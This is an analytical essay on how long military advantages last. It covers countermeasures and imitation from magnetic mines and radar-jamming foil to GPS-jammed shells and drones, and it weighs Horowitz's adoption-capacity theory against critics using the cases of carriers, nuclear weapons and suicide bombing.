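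The TB2 drone let its crew find a vehicle, fire at it and film the result with one machine. Azerbaijan had thus bought something close to a reconnaissance-strike complex for a small battlefield. But Armenia's air defences were mostly decades old, and Azerbaijani infantry still had to take the decisive town of Shusha on foot.

The Houthis, a movement that controls much of Yemen but is not its recognised government, did something similar in the Red Sea. They get weapons from Iran, and from November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles, sinking four by July 2025. They were also the first to fire anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat, which China had spent years developing. American destroyers shot down many of the drones with missiles that cost around $2 million each, and in April 2024 the US Navy's secretary told senators that the service had used nearly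 $1 billion worth of munitions in the region. The Houthis did not hit an American warship, and a $2 million missile is worth buying if it saves a destroyer worth about $2 billion. But the navy risked running out of interceptors before the Houthis ran out of drones.

Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, calls this combination "precise mass". Armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, but cheap commercial electronics now let them have many accurate ones. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Horowitz and Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, gives a hit rate above 80 per cent for Ukraine's low-cost precision systems. That can hardly be typical, since in the same month researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted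 drones failed to reach their targets. But such a drone costs about $500, so even at a failure rate of 80 per cent Ukraine spends about $2,500 for each one that reaches its target. Ukraine made more than a million of them in 2024. By January 2026 its government claimed that drones accounted for over 80 per cent of the Russian targets it destroyed.

Russia's long-range drones are a less obvious bargain. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, flies well over 1,000 kilometres with a warhead of about 50 kilograms. Estimates of its price vary widely, but at $35,000 each, about 40 would cost as much as one Tomahawk. If one in seven gets through, roughly the rate over Ukraine in 2025, each arrival costs $245,000, or $4,900 per kilogram of warhead, compared with about $3,200 for a Tomahawk that always arrived. On these figures the Shahed is no cheaper a way to deliver explosive.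 Its advantage is that a state with modest factories can launch hundreds in a night, and the defender has to spend something on nearly every one.

The United States was late to adopt cheap one-way attack drones. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022. In December 2025, the US military announced that it had sent its first squadron of such drones to the Middle East. An American company modelled them on the Shahed, and they cost about $35,000 each.

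## When did a countermeasure end an advantage before imitation did?

Defenders countered three new weapons within about seven months without having to copy them. British trawlers were detonating German magnetic mines less than seven months after the first ones appeared. German night fighters recovered from British radar-jamming foil in under four weeks, and Russian jammers made an American satellite-guided shell almost useless in about seven months.

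Brow notes that a high cost of entry pushes rivals to look for other ways of restoring the balance. A country that wants its own satellite-guided shell needs access to navigation satellites, electronics that survive being fired from a gun, and years of testing. To defeat the shell, it needs a transmitter that jams the satellite signals. A weapon is easiest to counter when it relies on one signal that a rival can find and disrupt. Tanks rely on no such signal, which may be why Germany could always destroy them but never made them useless.

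A country under attack also can't wait years to copy a weapon. But a countermeasure only defends against the weapon, and Britain could not threaten German ports by clearing mines from the Thames. Governments that can afford it therefore often develop both a countermeasure and a copy.

### The magnetic mine

An ordinary sea mine of the 1930s floated on a cable and exploded when a ship touched it. Minesweepers cleared these mines by cutting the cable. The German magnetic mine lay on the seabed with no cable to cut. A steel hull concentrates the earth's magnetic field, and the mine's trigger responded to that change as a ship passed overhead.

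Britain had laid magnetic mines off Belgium in 1918, without much success, and had a better one ready for production by 1939. According to *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, part of the British official naval history, the navy also tested a magnetic sweep in July 1939 that worked reasonably well against British mines. But designers could not build a sweep for German mines until they knew the "firing rule", the magnetic change that set off the mines.

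Ships began sinking off England's east coast in the first week of the war. In late 1939 Time reported that mines had sunk 27 ships off England in a fortnight, and at one point only one channel into the Port of London was open. On 22 or 23 November, a German aircraft dropped a mine in the shallows at Shoeburyness, on the Thames estuary. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry's team disarmed it at low tide. The Australian War Memorial records that the fuse went intact to the physicist Albert Wood, who took it apart with two assistants.

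The navy then had two countermeasures, degaussing and the LL sweep. To degauss a ship, crews ran a cable around it and passed a current through the cable to cancel the ship's magnetic field. The Engineer's *November 1945* traces the method to pre-war research for Britain's own mine. For the LL sweep, trawlers towed floating cables that sent pulses of current through the sea to set the mines off. The first four LL trawlers started work on 28 March 1940 and quickly exploded four mines, but the blasts badly damaged the trawlers.

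Losses to mines of all kinds fell from 77,116 tons of shipping in January to 19,799 in April. The new sweep accounts for only the last part of that decline. Germany also had few magnetic mines and laid none in the first half of April.

On the night of 13 April British bombers began laying magnetic mines in German waters. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters* reports that by the end of May the mines had sunk 24 ships for the loss of ten aircraft. Britain's countermeasure came about two weeks before its own magnetic mines, and both came quickly because Britain had worked on them before the war.

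German engineers responded with mines of reversed polarity, then with mines that ignored the first few ships to pass, and in October 1940 with mines triggered by sound. *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020) describes how the Royal Navy recovered an acoustic mine from a Welsh river mouth late that month. Before the end of the year, the navy was widely fitting ships with a vibrating hammer whose noise set off the mines. Mines kept sinking ships until 1945, but they never again came as close to closing the Thames.

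### Why Germany did not counter British radar

Britain had no monopoly on radar in 1940. The German Freya sets used shorter wavelengths and were more accurate than Chain Home, the line of British coastal stations that worked at about 12 metres. But only Britain had the Dowding system, named after the head of Fighter Command. It linked the stations to control rooms and fighter squadrons, so pilots could stay on the ground until raiders approached. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship.

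Chain Home should have been an easy target, since its masts stood in plain view and emitted a strong signal. In the summer of 1939 the Germans sent an airship to listen for it. Brow gives two explanations for why the mission failed. In one, the receivers were tuned to short wavelengths like those of German radars and missed the signal. In the other, German listeners detected the signal, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. In July 1940 Colonel Josef Schmid, the Luftwaffe's intelligence chief, issued a survey of British air power that did not mention the radar network.

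German bombers attacked several radar stations in August and put one, on the Isle of Wight, out of action for more than a week. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, soon lost interest because he thought the attacks achieved little. The closest Germany came to a countermeasure was bombing at night, when British fighters could rarely find their targets. But it had already postponed its invasion by the time it switched mainly to night raids.

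Brow puts Britain's radar advantage at about nine months, after which Germany turned its own radars into an effective warning system against British bombers. That figure is rough, because the Battle of Britain lasted less than four months. Germany had the radars, the money and a year's warning, but it failed to counter the British advantage because its experts assumed that the British would build radar the way Germany did.

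### Foil over Hamburg

A thin metal strip reflects radar best when it is half as long as the radar's wavelength. Germany's Würzburg ground radars, which directed guns, searchlights and fighters, used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, and the Lichtenstein radars in its night fighters used 61 centimetres, so a strip about 27 centimetres long would disturb both. The British learned the Lichtenstein wavelength in December 1942 by sending out a bomber as bait. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* recounts how the crew let a night fighter attack them, radioed home the details of its radar, and came down in the sea off Kent with four men wounded.

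Both sides had thought of dropping foil strips to confuse radar, and both held back for fear the enemy would do the same. In 1942 Göring even banned experiments on defending against them. The British kept their version, code-named Window, in reserve for more than a year while they made their own radars less vulnerable. Churchill approved its use in July 1943.

On the night of 24–25 July, 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips on their way to Hamburg. O'Dell writes in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that the echoes resembled those of 11,000 aircraft.

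| Raid or period | Share of bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, in similar weather | 7.2 per cent |
| Major raids on Germany, June 1943 | 5.4 per cent |
| Hamburg, first raid with Window, 24–25 July 1943 | 1.5 per cent |
| Next three raids on Hamburg, within ten days | 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August 1943 | 7 per cent |
| Raids on Germany, January 1944 | 6.3 per cent |
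| Nuremberg, 30–31 March 1944 | 11.9 per cent |

Monthly average losses show the German recovery more reliably than single raids do, because moonlight, weather and route affected the losses on any one night. The RAF bombed Peenemünde, for example, under a bright moon. German controllers stopped using radar to steer each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber stream, which the clouds of foil helped to reveal. Pilots flew into the stream and searched by eye. By early 1944 most German night fighters carried a new radar, the SN-2, which used frequencies that Window did not affect.

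Germany's defences recovered tactically in 24 days and technically in about six months. Germany first dropped its own foil over England in October 1943, so its defences had begun to recover before it copied the weapon. But Window still protected bombers from radar-guided guns. When strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers on the night of 24–25 March 1944, those guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

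The British kept a lead for longer when they had a replacement ready. German jamming impaired Gee, a radio navigation aid, over occupied Europe within five months of its first full use in March 1942. Oboe, a more accurate system that also relied on signals from England, lasted from December 1942 until January 1944, when German engineers examined a set from a crashed aircraft. They were jamming it within a week, and its hit rate fell from 90 per cent to under 25. The British had already built versions on other wavelengths. O'Dell adds that they kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, and that this worked for more than six months.

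### Satellite-guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers to its target by GPS. In 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that it was accurate to under 10 metres. GPS signals are very faint at ground level, so a modest transmitter can jam them or broadcast false ones.

The hit rate of Excalibur shells fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, according to a Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells reported by Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times. The data for the later months were incomplete. Two artillery commanders quoted in The Japan Times (2024) said Ukraine then stopped using the shells.

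Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reported a much faster decline to Congress, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes him as concluding that a new weapon's peak lasts only about two weeks. The seven-month series is better evidence because it comes from counted shells. The Russians may have begun to adapt within about two weeks, but the shell was worth firing for longer than that.

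American forces fired Excalibur in Iraq in 2007, so by the usual definition the countermeasure lag was about 16 years. But for most of that time, the enemies it was used against had no serious jammers. Russia had them before the first Excalibur shell reached Ukraine.

Jamming hampers satellite-guided bombs less than satellite-guided shells. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* gives a miss distance of up to 5 metres with GPS and up to 30 metres when the bomb relies on its motion sensors alone. A large bomb can still do a lot of damage from 30 metres away, but a shell that lands that far from a single gun probably won't destroy it. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that let such bombs home in on jammers.

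### How much of the stealth advantage survived

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with a type of missile that the Soviet Union had introduced in 1961. The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later said that his crew had spotted the aircraft with an old long-wave radar and switched on their guidance radar for only seconds at a time. The Americans had also made his job easier by flying F-117s along similar routes on successive nights.

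An F-117's shape hides it best from the short-wavelength radar that guides missiles. It hides the aircraft much less well from radar with a wavelength of about two metres, which is close to the size of its tail fins. But long-wavelength radar can't locate the aircraft precisely enough to aim a missile, so the defender still has to get a short-wavelength radar near it. When the Serbs shot down an F-117 in 1999, stealth aircraft had been in combat for more than nine years, and no other F-117 was ever shot down. NATO went on using the others. The Serbs had shown that the aircraft could be shot down, but they had no dependable way of doing it again.

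Long-range air defences are a more serious counter. Russia claims that the longest-range missile of its S-400 system can reach 400 kilometres. By the fourth-root rule, a thousandfold smaller radar cross-section cuts a 400-kilometre radar range to about 71 kilometres, so a stealth aircraft can still get close. But the tankers and radar aircraft that support it are large and easy to detect, so they have to stay hundreds of kilometres back. China has added missiles that can hit the airfields and carriers that stealth fighters fly from. American planners call this combination "anti-access" defences, and Brow writes that it had made the contest considerably more even by 2014.

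Stealth aircraft have kept most of their advantage against weaker opponents. In June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers attacked nuclear sites in Iran and returned undamaged, though Israel had spent the previous nine days destroying Iranian air defences. Stealth aircraft are probably still hard to track near China's coast, but fewer could get there and stay. No public evidence supports a percentage estimate of how much of the advantage remains.

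### Weapons with no good counter

Nobody could shoot down the German V-2 ballistic missile in flight. More than a thousand landed in Britain between September 1944 and March 1945, and the attacks stopped only when Allied armies pushed the launch crews out of range. Modern interceptors can hit ballistic missiles, and American destroyers have used them to do so in the Red Sea. A defense that misses a few missiles may be good enough against conventional warheads, but not against nuclear ones.

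If an enemy fires a hundred missiles at a defence that stops nine in ten, the defence prevents 90 per cent of the damage from conventional warheads. If the warheads are nuclear, the missiles that get through still destroy about ten cities. The chance of stopping all hundred is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 38,000, if each interception is independent.

The Soviet Union answered the American bomb with the threat of retaliation, which didn't require parity. Brow cites a count of 354 Soviet strategic warheads in 1960 against 3,127 American ones, and asks how many a country needs to avoid being at a disadvantage. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, partly because each expected the other to respond to such defences by building more missiles. The Soviet Union had to build its own bomb to deter the United States, so the date of imitation is the right one for judging the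 American monopoly.

### What imitation dates leave out

| Advantage | Time to a working counter | Time to the rival's own version |
|---|---|---|
| German magnetic mine, from September 1939 | 7 months | 7 months |
| British Window, from July 1943 | 24 days by tactics, about 6 months by new radar | Under 3 months |
| Excalibur in Ukraine, from January 2023 | 7 months | None reported |
| American stealth aircraft | 9 years from first combat, partial | 34 years from entry into service |
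| American atomic bomb, from August 1945 | None | 4 years to a first test, 6 to 8 years to bombs in service |

The advantage from a new weapon lasts until a rival imitates the weapon or fully counters it, whichever comes first. The average time to imitation across many cases therefore never understates the average length of the advantage, and it overstates that length whenever any rival found a full counter first.

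An effective countermeasure also removes much of the reason to copy a weapon. Russia has little need for its own Excalibur shell and might never build one. A historian who recorded only imitation would list Excalibur as an unbroken American monopoly since 2007, even though it was of little use against Russia by the autumn of 2023. Counting only imitation can therefore place some of the shortest advantages among the longest monopolies.

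Dating the end of an advantage from the first countermeasure makes the advantage look too short. By that measure, the tank's advantage ended on the first morning it was used, because field guns could already destroy tanks. Weapons can also stay partly effective after a counter appears. Under jamming, Excalibur kept about a ninth of its January hit rate, and a jammed bomb still lands within 30 metres of its target. A useful record needs both the date of the counter and a measure of how well the weapon worked afterwards, but nobody collected that measure for most historical weapons.

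## Why do some states adopt an innovation quickly and others never?

A state with no counter to a new weapon may still never copy it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers during the First World War, but in 2026 only the United States, France and China launch jets from carriers by catapult. Only ten states have ever built an atomic bomb. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, attributes such differences to the money and reorganisation that a new weapon requires. His explanation fits the aircraft carrier well, but suicide bombing, the case he tested on a large sample, supports it much less.

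### Money and reorganisation

Horowitz calls the money an innovation requires its financial intensity, and judges it mainly by the price of each unit of hardware. He also asks whether the technology has civilian uses, because private firms then pay for part of its development. A high price makes it harder to learn by trial. *Power and Arms* (Larsen 2018), a master's thesis that applies the theory to warships, notes that B-2 bombers cost one to two billion dollars each, which ruled out the kind of experimenting that cheap weapons allow.

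Organizational capital is a force's ability to change its recruiting, training and operations, and it is hard to measure. Horowitz reads internal documents to see how broadly a force defines its job. The US Marine Corps defines its job more broadly than the US Army does, which should make it easier for the Marines to adopt a new way of fighting. He uses budgets to see how much a force spends on experiments. He also counts the years since the state last changed its regime or lost a major war, because he thinks bureaucracies resist change more as they age. He estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires from how much the first adopter had.

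*Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, objects that this concept is vague enough to invite circular reasoning, since it is easy to infer a state's capacity from its success. It adds that some organisations may have grown old because they were good at adapting.

To adopt a weapon, a state must be able both to afford it and to reorganise its forces around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of states can afford it and a third can reorganise. If the two abilities are unrelated, only one state in nine can adopt the weapon. If rich states tend to have forces that are hard to reorganise, the share is smaller.

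| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who adopts, and how fast | Who gains | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few, slowly | The first adopter, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Rich states first, others as costs fall | Existing great powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | Most major powers, within years | Rising powers with few old weapons to replace | Battlefleet warfare |
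| Low | High | New or flexible forces quickly, old ones late or never | Small and new actors | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Nearly everyone who wants it, quickly | Nobody for long | None |

The last row follows from the same reasoning, though Horowitz has no case of that kind.

Larsen adds that great powers whose forces cannot make the change are especially likely to choose badly, because some would rather try and fail than accept a lower rank. Inventing a weapon doesn't ensure that a state will use it well either. Between 1850 and 1880 the French navy was the first to launch a steam battleship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship, but its officers could not agree on how to use them, and it never overtook Britain's.

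### How three navies built the aircraft carrier

In August 1917 Edwin Dunning, a British naval pilot, became the first person to land an aircraft on a moving ship, HMS Furious. He died attempting another landing five days later. In July 1918 seven aircraft from the ship bombed a German airship base and destroyed two Zeppelins. HMS Argus, the first ship with a full-length flight deck, joined the fleet that September, too late to fight.

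The United States commissioned its first carrier, the converted coal ship USS Langley, in March 1922. Japan followed with Hōshō in December. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history website, Britain had laid down HMS Hermes, the first ship designed as a carrier, in 1918, but Japan finished Hōshō sooner. British instructors had gone to Japan in 1921 to train its naval airmen.

Britain's early lead in aircraft carriers did not last, partly because of who controlled the aircraft. In April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force. For most of the next two decades the navy owned the carriers while the air force owned the aircraft and gave them low priority. The US Navy set up its own Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and from 1926 the law required the captain of every American carrier to be an aviator. An ambitious American officer could therefore make a career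 in flying, which was much harder in the Royal Navy.

American officers also experimented more. In the mid-1920s Captain Joseph Reeves told Langley's crews to park aircraft on the flight deck instead of stowing each one below after it landed. Within a few years the ship was operating 42 aircraft, up from about 14. The British kept stowing their aircraft below, so their carriers operated fewer. In an exercise in January 1929, the carrier USS Saratoga left the main fleet and launched about 70 aircraft in a mock attack on the Panama Canal.

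Van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997) stresses how technology, operations and organisation interacted in the British and American navies. The two navies also expected different wars. The British planned to fight in European waters, within reach of land-based bombers, so it made sense to give the new Illustrious class armoured flight decks, even though each ship then carried only about 36 aircraft. American fleet carriers, built for the Pacific, carried about 80. In *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), the historian Geoffrey Till concludes that the British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated naval air power before the war, the British most and the Japanese least, though they differed only in degree.

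The Royal Navy could still fight effectively with the carriers and aircraft it had. In November 1940, 21 biplanes from HMS Illustrious put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. Thirteen months later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers. The Americans did not group their carriers on a similar scale until late 1943.

| What counts | First | Next | Lag |
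|---|---|---|---|
| Ship with a full-length flight deck | Britain, September 1918 | United States, March 1922 | 3½ years |
| Ship designed as a carrier | Japan, December 1922 | Britain, February 1924 | 14 months |
| Large group of carriers attacking together | Japan, December 1941 | United States, late 1943 | about 2 years |
| Nuclear-powered carrier | United States, November 1961 | France, an ally, May 2001 | 39 years; no rival yet |

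The United States was far from dominating carrier warfare before World War II, but by the summer of 1945, according to *Passing the Baton*, its carrier fleet was larger than all others combined, and it still is. Japan ran out of trained pilots before it ran out of ships. In October 1944 its admirals used four carriers, with little more than a hundred aircraft among them, as bait for the American fleet.

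### Counter, ally or stay neutral

After 1945 Britain sold or lent small surplus carriers to several countries, including Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. These countries never developed carrier warfare as Horowitz defines it, with large carriers, their escorts and their aircraft operating together far from home. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands all gave up their carriers between 1968 and 1982 and relied on the American fleet instead. Relying on an ally is one alternative to copying a weapon, along with countering it and staying neutral.

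According to Larsen, countering suits a state that hopes to adopt the weapon later but needs protection now, or one that can never adopt it and does not want to change its foreign policy. The Soviet Union spent decades building submarines and missile-carrying bombers to sink American carriers, and its first carrier with a full-length flight deck for ordinary jets did not join the fleet until about 1990. In October 1967, small Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with Soviet missiles, which showed other navies how effective a cheap counter could be. In a review of Horowitz's book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Albert Chavez quotes Horowitz's conclusion that countering carriers with submarines and missiles became a "vastly more preferred strategy" than building them.

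Argentina tried both an aircraft carrier and land-based jets armed with missiles. It had bought its carrier from the Netherlands, but called the ship back to coastal waters in May 1982, during the Falklands War, after a British submarine sank an Argentine cruiser. Two days after the cruiser sank, a jet flying from land hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with a French missile, and the destroyer later sank.

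Neutrality is harder to illustrate, because most neutral states were neutral before the new weapon appeared. Sweden, for example, was already neutral when it gave up its atomic bomb research in the 1960s.

Britain had the skills for carrier warfare but still dropped out for a time. In the 1950s its engineers invented the steam catapult and the angled flight deck, which the US Navy soon adopted. The government cancelled a new large carrier in 1966 to save money and retired its last carrier with catapults in 1979. This supports the financial half of Horowitz's theory. But a reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz sets the standard for adopting carrier warfare so high that only the United States meets it, although France also operates a carrier with catapults. A looser standard would make carrier warfare look less exclusive.

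### Nuclear weapons and battleships

Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as very expensive but easy for a force to absorb, since even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. He expected the number of nuclear states to grow slowly, as knowledge spread and the price fell. A poor state can also spread the cost over many years and still end up with a useful weapon, as Pakistan and North Korea did, whereas a navy that wants battleships cannot.

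Cost does not explain why many richer states have no nuclear weapons. The Yale Review of International Studies reviewer points out that South Korea gave up its nuclear programme after the United States promised to protect it. In 2004 the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way compared many countries over several decades and found that states were more likely to pursue the bomb if they were more developed, faced serious threats or lacked a great power's protection.

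The battleship falls in the middle on both of Horowitz's scales. Larsen describes how, in the steam-and-steel navies, sailors who had learned to climb rigging had to learn to take engines apart, and gunnery officers had to learn enough mathematics to plot a shell's path. But officers still expected large ships to decide battles with guns, so they did not have to give up their idea of the job. That helps explain why Germany could follow HMS Dreadnought within three years. In the same years that the British navy accepted Dreadnought, Admiral Fisher failed to persuade it to defend Britain with torpedo boats and submarines, which would have required officers to give up that idea of the job.

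### Suicide bombing as a test

Four cases are too few for statistics, but hundreds of terrorist groups have had to decide whether to use suicide attacks. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* treats these attacks as a military innovation that costs very little money but requires a group to change how it recruits and trains, and to accept the loss of its members. Horowitz argues that established groups should find this hardest. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Basque group ETA were all active before Hezbollah, a Shia movement in Lebanon, made the tactic famous in 1982 and 1983. None of them adopted it in the following years. The IRA's own documents listed its volunteers' safety among the criteria for a successful operation.

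Horowitz started with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He estimated each group's chance of using suicide attacks with logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, and measured organizational capital by the group's age.

Each extra year of a group's age cut its odds of adopting suicide attacks by about 6 per cent without controls, and by about 5 per cent after controlling for motives, regions and links to al-Qaeda. The effect came almost entirely from religious groups. A religious group had an estimated 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting if it was no more than five years old, 27 per cent at fifteen, and 15 per cent at twenty-two. Young non-religious groups never had more than an estimated 7.5 per cent chance, and age made no significant difference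 to them. Groups with nationalist motives were no more likely to adopt than others, which counts against Robert Pape's theory that foreign occupation drives suicide attacks.

He also found that groups learned from each other. A strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds of adopting suicide attacks by about six. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them members of Hamas, to Lebanon, where Hezbollah apparently trained some of them. Al-Qaeda also sent people to learn from Hezbollah, despite their theological differences. The Tamil Tigers, a non-religious group in Sri Lanka, carried out 191 suicide attacks by 2003, nearly as many as all the groups in the Middle East combined. They had begun their insurgency just as the tactic became known, which fits his emphasis on young groups.

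### What the Gillis got right

Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, argue that this case does not support the theory. They say age is a poor measure of flexibility because, in the management research behind the theory, size makes firms rigid at least as much as age does. When they used size instead, larger groups were no less likely to adopt, and in some versions of the test they were more likely.

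Their more damaging objection is to how Horowitz calculated age. He subtracted the year a group was founded from 2006, even if the group had broken up long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 as one year old. The variable measures how long ago a group was founded rather than how much time it had to become rigid.

They also object that Horowitz assumes every group wanted to use suicide attacks, so he treats groups that chose not to as unable to. As a rough measure of how much a group had to gain, they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to use suicide attacks, and Horowitz's age variable was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level in seven of nine models.

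Horowitz replied in 2015 that his theory depends on when a group formed relative to the first suicide attacks, not on its size. Groups founded before 1981 should therefore be less likely to adopt the tactic than later ones. He also doubted that tanks are very relevant to suicide attacks, since the attackers usually hit fixed targets and Hamas bombed buses. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli answer that his original article had suggested size might matter if the data existed, and that they had collected those data. They add that 18 of his 41 adopters formed after 11 September 2001. These groups may have formed to fight this way, which would make their youth a result of the tactic's popularity.

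The Gillis are right about age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all groups are equally flexible, and that a group's yearly chance of adopting is 1 per cent in the 1980s and 10 per cent after 2001. Over five years, a group then has about a 5 per cent chance of adopting in the first period and a 41 per cent chance in the second. Horowitz's method would count the later group as "younger" and so make it look more flexible. A better test would compare groups of different real ages in the same year. Horowitz does list the adopters' ages at adoption, and most were young, but most terrorist groups are probably young in any year.

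The Gillis' explanation is less well supported than their criticism. By their count, 64.5 per cent of suicide attacks hit security targets and 12.2 per cent political ones, which supports the idea that groups use them against well-protected enemies. But their data on mechanisation stop in 2001, before suicide attacks became most common, and cover each army as a whole rather than the places that groups attacked.

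Horowitz's finding about links between groups holds up better, although some groups may have sought help only after deciding to adopt. The dispute also does not affect his naval cases. The Gillis also think that organisational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, and have argued that this is true of drone warfare.

### Need, status and culture

Horowitz explains which states can adopt an innovation, but not which ones want to. Kenneth Waltz expected competing states to copy whatever works because those that don't will suffer. João Resende-Santos found support for this in late nineteenth-century South America, where the states facing the greatest threats copied foreign armies most thoroughly. Chile, for example, hired German officers in the 1880s to remodel its army, and Argentina, its rival, later did the same.

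States also copy for status. The political scientist Theo Farrell has described how the Irish army between the world wars modelled itself on larger armies, although Ireland was small and poor and had little use for that kind of force. A state that copies for status may buy the equipment without ever learning to use it well.

Emily Goldman and Leslie Eliason's *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas* (2003), a collection of historical cases, gives more weight to local culture. Goldman later argued that societies tolerant of foreign ideas are more likely to seriously try to adopt them, especially when they feel threatened. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (Braun and Genkin 2014) links terrorist groups' use of suicide bombing to collectivism, the cultural tendency to put the group before the individual. Culture is difficult to separate from organizational capital.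 If a navy's officers despise flying, we could say it has the wrong culture or too little organizational capital, and in either case we would expect it to neglect carriers.

Horowitz has since given more weight to need. In *To compete or strategically retreat?*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2025) argue that threats from other states had a significant effect on the slow spread of the reconnaissance-strike complex after the 1991 Gulf War, though not in the way scholars usually assume. China's carriers show why a forecaster has to consider both need and capacity. The United States sent carriers towards Taiwan in 1996, which gave China a strong reason to want its own. China did not commission its first, rebuilt from an unfinished Soviet ship, until 2012, or its first with catapults until 2025.

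## Is military technology spreading faster than it used to?

Countries now adopt new civilian technologies much sooner after their invention than they did in the nineteenth century, but the most advanced weapons seem to be spreading more slowly. Germany matched HMS Dreadnought in under three years, while China took almost twelve years after the American F-22 entered service to field a stealth fighter of its own. Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from these two trends, mostly because they were measuring different things.

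### The case for acceleration

The best evidence for acceleration comes from civilian goods. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries began using 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, with data from 1820 to 2003. Few countries recorded the year they first used a technology, so the two economists inferred it from how use grew afterwards. Leaving out an adjustment for income, their model is roughly

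log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where t is the year and T is the year of adoption. The slope of the last term is c/(t − T), so it is five times steeper ten years after adoption than fifty years after. A country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn took b and c from American data, which they trusted most, and then estimated a and T for every other country.

The study produced usable estimates for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention (the published 2010 version gives 45). Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster. That rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began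 long before the internet.

Single estimates can be badly wrong. The model dates Japan's adoption of steam and motor ships to 1901, although Japanese companies were running steamers in the 1870s. The averages are more reliable, but they understate the lags for recent technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the UN's intellectual property agency, estimates an average lag of 117 years for cotton spindles, invented in 1779, and two years for 4G mobile networks, introduced in 2009. Its 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and the slowest adopters are missing, which is the problem of censored cases again.

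Much of the acceleration in technology's spread comes from poor countries catching up. Fink and colleagues estimate that a technology invented a century after another takes about 30 per cent as long to reach developing economies and about half as long to reach rich ones. Most of a military leader's likely rivals are not among the poorest countries, so the smaller change, in rich countries, is probably the better guide.

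Second, a country can adopt a technology without using it much. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries had converged while intensity of use had diverged. Fink and colleagues estimated that developing economies used technologies at 53 per cent of rich countries' intensity on average, and telephones at only about 28 per cent. They found the gap closing for mobile networks, but those figures count people within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

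Countries also adopt civilian technology more easily because they can buy what they cannot make. Telephone companies want foreign customers, whereas the US Congress has banned exports of the F-22 even to allies. Still, many scholars expected weapons to spread the way civilian technology does, since commercial firms now do much of the research that armies rely on. Horowitz warned that this could make military technology "lootable", because rivals could quickly take apart and copy what others had built.

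### The case against

Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, partly because they are more complex. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each component may interfere with others. Five hundred components make about 125,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 make 45 billion, though most of those pairs never interact. The component counts are rough, and the older ones probably leave out small parts that the newer ones include, since Soviet engineers catalogued 105,000 parts in the B-29 of the 1940s.

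As weapons become more complex, a country needs more equipment and expertise to copy them. In the First World War, car makers could switch to aircraft and tanks using much of the same machinery and know-how. Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Weapons makers now need supersonic wind tunnels, special radars and machine tools more precise than any civilian firm uses. Skills can also take years to build, and American shipyard workers need six to eight years to come close to full productivity.

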